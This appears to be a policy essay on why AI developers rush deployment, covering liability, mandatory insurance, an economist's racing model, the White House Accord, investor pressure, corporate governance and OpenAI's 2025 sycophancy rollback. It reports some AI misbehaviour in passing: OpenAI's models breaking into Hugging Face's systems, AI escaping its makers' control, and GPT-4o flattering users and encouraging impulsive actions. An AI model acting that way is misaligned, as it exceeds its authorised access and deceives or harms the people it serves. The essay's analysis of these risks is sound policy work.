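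Victims may also be unable to trace the harm. If a criminal uses an AI model to write the code for an attack on a hospital, the hospital has to find out which model the criminal used, and the evidence is probably in the developer's records. The hospital must then show that the model made a difference, although the criminal might have got the same help from another company's model. The developer will also argue that the criminal chose to attack. Other harm never reaches a court because each victim loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer or doesn't know that an AI system was involved.

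Weil proposes a way to make companies pay for disasters too large to compensate. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. Suppose a model causes $1 million of damage, and the jury decides that the same conduct had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $100 million, so the company would pay $101 million in total. This would give companies a financial reason to prevent catastrophes.

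The jury would have to estimate a probability on which experts disagree widely. The award would also be a hundred times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the damage would be constitutional. Legislatures could help by writing such penalties into law, but someone would still have to estimate the risk.

### Making insurers look

A law that required insurance would turn a possible future loss into a bill the company has to pay now. If the monopolist has a 2 percent chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of harm to others, an insurer will want at least $1 billion to cover it. A month of testing that halves the chance should cut the premium by $500 million, five times what the month costs. This works even if the company has little money of its own, because the insurer pays the victims.

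But the insurer must be able to pay $50 billion and to tell how much safer a month of testing makes the model. Insurers usually learn this from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes. If the insurer charges careful and careless developers the same, insurance makes haste worse, because the company has already paid its premium and gains nothing by preventing an accident.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the 2025 paper on safety spending, suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes and leaving routine accidents to the market. It favours a specialised insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Developers that owned a mutual would pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to inspect each other. The paper also suggests barring a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the risk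 would stay within the company.

Nuclear power has a scheme of this kind. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The act caps the industry's total liability, now at roughly $16 billion, so operators do not pay for harm above that amount. Under a similar cap, AI developers would still not pay for all the harm from the largest disasters.

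### Lawsuits against OpenAI and a draft law

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. It replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

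An attorney general can sue on behalf of the public, so a case doesn't depend on each victim finding a lawyer. This partly solves the problem of harm that never reaches a court. But most of the people in these complaints were OpenAI's own users, whose families can see and document what happened to them. The suits may make developers test more carefully for such harm, while doing little about a rare catastrophe that has no victims yet. The suits also concern what OpenAI told the public, so the company could reduce its legal risk partly by promising less.

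A draft law in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The clause seems to cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had been careless, but the draft, depending on its final wording, might require it to show only that OpenAI's models had broken in.

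The clause would be less useful when a model does exactly what a criminal asks, because the developer could argue that the model worked as designed. It also would not help victims collect more than the company owns.

### Three reasons to hurry

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would remove one reason to rush, but they would still have the prize for beating a rival. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure both incentives with a model of three developers during what Gan calls takeoff, the period leading up to AI that surpasses human scientists.

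Each developer divides its chips among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. At full speed, half the chips go to research on stronger models and 5 percent to safety, and takeoff lasts 18 months. The number of chips doubles every six months, and by the end a given number of chips produces research ten times as fast as at the start. The first half of the progress therefore takes about 15 months and the second half only three. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months.

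The danger is that an AI system with goals its makers did not intend escapes their control. Gan assumes that half of this danger comes from using a dangerous model, which adds risk every month, and half from training stronger models with unknown properties, which adds risk with every step forward. Safety research lowers both, and a year of it at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Slowing down gives this research more time, but it also means more months with dangerous models in use. If safety research taught developers nothing, even a common rule would not slow them down.

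Three forces decide how fast the developers go. The first is discounting, because a developer values a profit less the later it comes. Gan sets the rate at 3 percent a year, so a month's delay costs 0.25 percent of the final profit. If the three developers acted as one, they would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered the danger by at least that much. (Gan measures the danger by adding up the monthly risks, so these figures are not changes in the final chance of catastrophe.)

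The second is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins them all, but a company that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger. A month of delay must therefore be three times as useful before a company will accept it alone, which raises the requirement to 0.75 percent.

The third is the contest, in which Gan assumes that half of the industry's final value goes to one winner. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, up from 33 percent. Each month of delay costs a developer another 2.5 percent of its expected value by making it less likely to win. Discounting brings the total to 2.75 percent, and the externality triples that to about 8.3 percent.

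| Forces at work | Fall in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Share of chips in research on stronger models | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, externality and contest (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Discounting and contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting and externality | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting alone (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

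The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for the length of takeoff, and the other figures are Gan's own. The chance of catastrophe under a common rule falls further, to 4.1 percent, if every developer also puts a quarter of its chips into safety research.

The 69-month scenario requires research to nearly stop, which is not a realistic policy. Developers would use only about one chip in 1,700 to build stronger models. They would still finish in under six years because Gan assumes that the number of chips keeps doubling regardless, reaching almost 3,000 times the starting number by the end. It is unclear who would pay for those chips if research had nearly stopped. A shared rule that could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

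### Why the order of removal matters

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of the total reduction. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest lowers the chance by only a further 27 points, or 39 percent of the total. Gan reports the average of these two shares, 65 percent.

The two answers differ so much because the externality multiplies the effect of the contest. The contest alone raises the required fall in danger by 2.5 points, and the externality alone raises it by half a point. Together they raise it by 8 points, and the remaining 5 exist only because both are present. Removing either force first therefore also removes those 5 points. An average splits them evenly between the two forces, which is fair but doesn't mean that the contest causes half of them.

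The order also matters for policy. If liability made each developer account for all the danger its own research creates, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33 percent even if the race continued. That would be 61 percent of the effect of a common rule. Ending the race but leaving the externality in place would achieve 91 percent of that effect.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest matters less. Removing it closes 69 percent of the gap if done before removing the externality and 20 percent if done after. The average is 44 percent, so the externality accounts for more of the gap on average. Gan chose 25 percent as a cautious lower value. It matches a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

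These percentages are shares of the risk, but haste is measured in time. By Gan's formula, competition accounts on average for about 68 percent of the extra months in the high-risk case and 44 percent in the low-risk case, so using months instead of risk makes little difference.

The externality in this model is also narrower than harm to outsiders. It covers only the losses that one developer's speed causes the other two, because the common rule maximises the companies' combined profit and leaves out the public's losses. A single company would have no externality in Gan's sense, so the model would not capture the monopolist's haste in the first example. Every catastrophe in the model also destroys the companies, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But an attack with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people and leave the developer in business. Gan's figures probably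 understate the role of the externality for such harm.

### The contest as a remainder

A more basic weakness of Gan's estimate is that Gan did not measure the strength of competition. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their chips into research, and calculated that at this speed another month of delay would lower the danger by 8.3 percent. Developers influenced only by discounting and the externality would accept that delay, since they require a reduction of only 0.75 percent. Gan then set the strength of competition to account for the remaining 7.5 points.

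The fitted strength of the contest therefore includes the effects of everything else that makes developers hurry. Gan acknowledges that the fitting largely determines how much of the required fall in danger each force accounts for. But the same problem affects the 65 percent, because both removals start from a race whose strength Gan fitted this way.

Investors may explain part of the remainder. Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year is low for investors in risky technology companies. If they want 20 percent, a month's delay costs 1.7 percent of the final profit. The externality triples that to 5 percent, so the contest has to add only about 3.3 points to produce the same speed. Changing this one assumption cuts the contest's strength by more than half, even though the rivals and the prize stay the same.

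Beliefs can have an even larger effect. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent but developers think it is 25 percent. Another month of delay seems to lower the danger by only 1.7 percent, so competition has to explain only about 1 point instead of 7.5. Below a believed chance of about 12 percent, the model explains the haste without competition. At 10 percent, a month seems to lower the danger by 0.63 percent, which is less than the 0.75 percent that developers require even without a prize. They would put more than half their chips into research even without competition, because they discount the future and ignore the danger to each other.

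Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers have produced median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates are not directly comparable with Gan's own figures, because they also allow for AI never taking off or developers slowing down. But they are close enough to the limit that beliefs could account for much of what Gan attributes to competition.

The fit also fails when takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A fast takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so a company that hurries spends less time exposed to it. In a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals put half their chips into research would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could than by matching them, however strong the contest. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so a takeoff this short is a realistic possibility. If Gan keeps the contest at its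 original strength instead of refitting it, developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95 percent of their chips into research, the most the model allows.

The fit depends on two other assumptions. It fails if a year's pause at the start of takeoff would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent (Gan assumes 40 percent), because safety research would then be too slow to make waiting worthwhile. It also fails if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from models in use rather than from training stronger ones, because slowing down prolongs the danger from models in use.

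Gan also changed the inputs one at a time. Removing the contest first closed between 69 and 96 percent of the gap, and the average over both orders fell below half only in the 25 percent case. The result therefore does not depend on most of the details, but these tests don't show that the remainder is competition, because in nearly all of them Gan again fitted the contest to the assumed speed.

The model is better evidence that the two forces strengthen each other than it is of how much haste each one causes, because the first finding requires only a prize and a shared danger. Gan also finds that more developers mean more danger, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do in their model of market size. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers and 81 percent with four.

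### One careful developer, or no secrets

In Gan's model, if one developer alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce the share of their chips used for research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement a common rule would bring. If the first developer cuts its research only to 10 percent, its rivals reduce theirs to 46 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent.

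In this example, one company's restraint cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is a large benefit, and no careless rival speeds up to take advantage of it. But by Gan's formulas, the careful company finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected value falls by about a fifth, even after counting the greater chance of survival, while each rival's more than doubles.

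The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. Under Gan's main assumptions, they do not react to a very small slowdown. If the prize is smaller relative to what every surviving company keeps, they speed up in response to a small slowdown. The outcome Anthropic fears, in which a less careful company sets the pace, is therefore possible in the model, but not under its main assumptions.

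Complete openness works much better. If every developer immediately published its research on stronger models, a discovery by one would help all three equally, so none could get ahead and the competition would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because one developer's research would bring forward everyone's profits along with everyone's danger. Each developer would then weigh the full danger against the full benefit, and all three would slow to the pace set by the common rule, even if that rule were not in place.

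Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when the teams learn how capable their rivals are. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Learning only that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to hurry, but a team that receives all of its rival's discoveries cannot fall behind.

In practice, developers would not share everything immediately. A developer that published six months late would keep a six-month lead, and one that held back its best work would still have something to race for. Foreign companies and criminals could also read the published results. Gan's model omits both possibilities, the second because it counts only the danger that developers lose control of their systems. Immediate publication could be the most dangerous policy for a discovery that makes it easier to design a virus.

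### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

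The signatories begin from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then promise four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

| Layer | What each company promises |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" |
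| Internal team | To give a team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" |
| Board committee | To have an independent committee of directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors |

The promise about hacking would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The first layer also covers training, so it applies to models before release. But the outside auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so an auditor could approve every control at a company that had tested a model for a week when the model needed three months of testing.

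The accord is voluntary, with no penalties for breaking it, though its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. As Gan points out, the accord also does not limit how fast the companies develop AI or require them to publish the audit results. A customer or insurer therefore might not be able to use an audit to tell a careful company from a careless one.

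In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because a developer gains as much from speed after signing as before. Its audits could still make development safer, but the developers would offset part of the improvement by going faster. If all three put 25 percent of their chips into safety instead of 5 percent, any given speed would be less dangerous, so they would put the remaining 75 percent into research on stronger models, up from 50 percent. The chance of catastrophe would then be 53.6 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the faster race would cancel about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

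This calculation depends on the same fitted contest as the rest of the model. Gan also doesn't model the work of auditors and directors, so the result doesn't show that their work is useless. For example, a board committee that receives a bad audit report may postpone a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra after failed tests.

Reactions to the accord mostly followed people's views on regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a route to a standard for self-regulation, though with questions left open. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Both descriptions fit the text, in which the companies promised to supervise themselves after asking for help to slow down.

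A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies in November to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. It expected more investigations after the elections. A company that advertised its audits and then skipped them might face a claim like those against OpenAI, that it had misled the public about safety. This risk might also lead companies to promise as little as possible.

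On 3 December, the companies and the leaders of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four central goals of the accord. The companies are to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord also provides for regular meetings to set common safety standards. Gan notes that such meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and a shared limit on the pace of research would raise them too. Gan distinguishes agreements about pace from agreements about prices or output, though that might not satisfy a court.

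If Congress wrote the four layers into law, every developer would have to follow them, but each could still choose its own speed. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for what their models do and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is therefore closer to Gan's common rule than the accord is, and it would address both causes of haste. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, which is about as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's race.

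## Investors, owners and internal targets

Even if a law limited developers' speed and made them pay for accidents, they would still have to satisfy investors. Frontier developers have promised to spend far more on computing power than their customers have paid them so far, and the investors who cover the difference expect a large return. Inside the company, managers judge a new model by targets, such as how many users like it. Both pressures could lead a company to release a model earlier, perhaps even if it had no rivals.

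### How orders for chips become deadlines

Developers order computing power long before they need it, and must pay for it whether or not they have a finished model to run. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. Developers raise much of this money from investors, who value a company by what they think it will earn years from now. Each new model helps persuade them that the growth will come. Mills writes that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep offering better models to justify valuations in the trillions. If a launch is delayed, a developer may raise less from its next sale of shares while still owing money for the computing power it ordered.

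Anthropic had to publish its finances when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The sale on 19 November raised $81.34 billion at $83 a share, a record for a first public offering, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). In the first nine months of the year, Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion and a net loss of $104 billion. Most of that loss probably reflects accounting rules, not a shortage of cash. In the first half of the year, $72.4 billion of an $80.7 billion loss came from notes that investors could exchange for shares, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. When the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Its operating loss for those six months was only $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

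Anthropic's spending commitments are a better measure of the pressure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts them at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that pace, annual sales would be about $67 billion, less than the year's commitments. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times those annual sales. Both the spending and the share price are based on the expectation that sales will grow a great deal.

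Even so, Anthropic isn't short of money. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expects about $117 billion from its November share sales after fees. Together, these would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced eleven days after its shares began trading could not have endangered the company. OpenAI still has to win over public investors, and Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, puts its share sale in 2027.

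### A developer with investors but no rivals

Suppose the only AI developer needs $50 billion for its next chips and plans to sell shares in June. If its new model is out by then, investors will value the company at $500 billion and take 10 percent of it. Now suppose the testers ask for two more months. The delay won't lose the company any customers, because they have no other developer to turn to. But investors can't tell whether the delay means careful testing or a failed model, so they value the company at $400 billion and want 12.5 percent. If the model turns out to be fine, the delay will have cost the original owners an extra 2.5 percent of a $500 billion company, or $12.5 billion.

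The economist Jeremy Stein analysed this kind of trap in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). Managers sacrifice later profits to make the company look healthy today. Investors know this and allow for it, so if a manager stops, they think something has gone wrong. The argument doesn't depend on the company having competitors. When John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety testing is similar, because it costs money now and outsiders can't easily see the benefit. But most of these executives' companies presumably had competitors, so the survey doesn't show what the executives would do without competition.

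Theranos, an American blood-testing company, came closer to being a sole developer. It told investors it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood, which no other company was close to offering. In September 2013 it began testing patients at Walgreens pharmacies, although its own device could do only about a dozen kinds of test and it ran the rest on ordinary machines. Prosecutors later said the company had been running out of money, and a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Rivalry still played a part. The journalist John Carreyrou reports in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Walgreens went ahead despite doubts about the technology partly because it feared CVS, a competing chain, would sign with Theranos instead.

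Google's history suggests that rivals matter more. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent company, so other shareholders can't outvote them. In 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from the public, partly out of concern for its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and just over two months later Google announced a competing product, Bard. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tried Bard before its launch had objected, and that one had called it "a pathological liar". The founders controlled Google before and after ChatGPT, so a change of owners can't explain why it sped up.

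Theranos was a fraud, and two companies are too few to settle the question. But they fit the idea that investors alone can make a company rush to meet a particular date, such as a share sale or a promised launch, while a strong rival can change the pace of the whole company. Developers order so many chips partly to keep up with each other, so a sole developer would probably need less outside money and face less pressure from investors.

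### Owners whom shareholders cannot outvote

If impatient shareholders were the main cause of rushed releases, companies they don't control should move more slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to limit their investors' control.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing, Anthropic describes two further protections. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to a passage of the filing quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,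 Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The founders keep this power until the number of founders in the group has been below three for 90 days.

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a business under the non-profit's control. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits when they make decisions about safety.

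| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Trust elects four of the seven, and the founders' share decides the other three | The Foundation appoints all of them |
| Financial stake of the controlling body | None | About a quarter of the company at the time of the restructuring |
| Separation from the company's board | The trustees are a separate group from the directors | Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board |
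| Special arrangements for safety | A board committee on safety and risk | A Foundation committee with a veto over safety decisions |

These protections have not reliably slowed either company. OpenAI cut its testing from months to days by April 2025, when the non-profit still had full control and the company capped its investors' returns. In February 2026, nine months before it had any public shareholders, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in the filing that it won't slow down on its own and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to automate AI research. The founders can outvote every other shareholder, but they give competition as a reason to keep going.

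Both companies held models back later in 2026, so the protections may at least make restraint easier. Anthropic's directors were able to announce a delay in November without fearing that shareholders would replace them. But the share price rose on the morning of the announcement, so nobody has yet seen what the company does when investors object.

The founders have a personal stake in the share price, even though they are free of shareholders' votes. By Lichtenberg's figures, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that, which weakens the personal motive but still leaves about $4 billion. Suppliers also have influence. In November, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others bought shares that carry no ordinary votes, and Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised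 financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to press for a faster release.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares did not seem to expect its public mission to cost them much. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal duty to the public might make some investors pay less for its stock, but Anthropic sold its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78. Perhaps investors thought safety would be good for business, or doubted that Anthropic would give up much profit for it.

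### Whether such companies drift towards profit

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, describes one way a company can lose its principles. Suppose a bidder wants to buy a careful company and cut its safety testing to earn more. It offers each small shareholder slightly more than their shares are worth. Most of them may prefer that the company stay careful, but one person's refusal would hardly affect the outcome, so each sells. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, discusses this problem at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's founder share blocks this kind of takeover, because a bidder could buy every ordinary share and still have less than half the vote.

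Employees can also push a company towards profit. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Gioino recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took Altman back. The staff had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The board had the legal power to refuse, but OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff.

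Gioino describes research by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who warn that people appointed to protect a mission can damage it. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever accepted an independent board with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Investors sold Unilever shares, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors most worried about safety lost their seats and Altman stayed.

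Fried thinks Anthropic's Trust is a better design because a large enough majority of investors could abolish it. The trustees can push the company in a certain direction, but "they can't go too far". If this is right, the Trust might secure an extra month of testing but would probably back down if a pause cost investors too much. But Fried wrote before the October filing, from which Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The LessWrong user loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check all its terms.

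Mowshowitz also describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October, its four members were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may choose excellent directors without being able to tell whether a model needs another month of testing.

### An update that users liked

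In late April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the change within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

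The problem began in post-training, where OpenAI combines several reward signals to decide which of the model's answers count as good. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

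OpenAI then reviewed the new model in four ways:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure that blocked the launch |
| Hands-on use by experts | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's guidelines | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
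| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not name the problem either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

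OpenAI released an update that had good test results even though a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It wrote that it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

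The user trial was a poor check because it measured the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to win. Someone with a bad business plan may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises it, and if the business fails months later, OpenAI will probably never hear about it. A longer trial would have collected more thumbs-ups, so extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to measure something else.

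In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had already found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that training on such preferences can make models more sycophantic. A competent outsider in April 2025 would therefore have wanted a test for flattery before a launch that gave users' ratings more weight, and by that standard the release was rushed.

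### Whether the targets come from rivals

Critics reply that investors and internal targets matter only because rivals exist. Mills supports this point, writing that developers will have to make a profit on their enormous investment, "which means outpacing competitors". A company without rivals could disappoint its users for a while and still keep most of them.

In its own account of the April update, OpenAI mentions no rival and no deadline. This is only weak evidence that competition played no part, because a company explaining a mistake may prefer not to mention such things. But rivals were not necessary for this failure. If OpenAI had had no competitors that spring and had trained and tested the update in the same way, the model would still have flattered people, the tests would still have missed it, and the trial would still have looked good. Even with competitors, the model would probably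 have flattered people less if OpenAI had given no weight to user approval, and the experts' doubts would have counted for more.

A developer with no rivals would also have reasons to measure user approval, since people can stop paying for a chatbot without switching to another, and investors watch how many users a company has. Even a public agency might rely on user ratings, because they are quick and easy to collect. Competition makes managers care more about approval, but approval would be no more accurate a measure without it.

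GPT-4o's original launch is harder to interpret. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the model's safety tests into one week that May, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI seems to have been keeping to its own schedule, but it may also have chosen the date because Google's annual developer conference began the next day. Either reason alone might have been enough for OpenAI to rush the tests.

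By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI was explicitly tying competition to its internal targets. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation, that the head of ChatGPT had told staff in October that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo of goals, including raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

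## The argument that capitalism is the cause, and its critics

Rival companies, impatient investors and targets for daily users are ordinary features of capitalism, an economic system in which private owners invest money, hire workers and compete to sell what they produce at a profit. If one system produces all of these pressures, it may be the cause behind the other causes. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

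1. The leading AI developers are companies that seek profit.
2. Such companies often earn more by releasing a system before they know that it is safe.
3. Developers would gain much less from an early release under another economic system.
4. Capitalism is therefore the main cause of rushed deployment.

The best-known critics of capitalism's role in AI each defend parts of this argument, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether anyone should slow it down.

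### What the critics of capitalism claim

The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein in a 2021 interview that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". Kottke.org reprinted the passage as *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*. Chiang thought people would fear new technology much less if the whole world worked like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income, because they mostly worry that companies will use technology to cut costs by laying people off.

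This claim is about who gets hurt and has little to do with why developers rush. Danish companies also have private owners and competitors, so a Danish AI developer would have the usual reasons to launch before its rivals. A generous welfare state makes losing a job easier to bear, but it can't do much about an epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help.

In an earlier essay, published by BuzzFeed in December 2017, Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this machine behaved like a technology start-up that grows as fast as it can and crushes its competitors. He concluded that Silicon Valley's billionaires had imagined "a devil in their own image". He saw the companies as the real danger and didn't take the machine seriously.

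The journalist Garrison Lovely, a socialist, takes both dangers seriously. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, he argued that profit-seeking companies would keep imposing risks on people who never agreed to them. He summed up the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". His later book, *Obsolete*, offers a plan for deciding AI's future democratically. According to Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Lovely treats the replacement of human workers as a political problem and points out that the companies have been remarkably open about wanting it.

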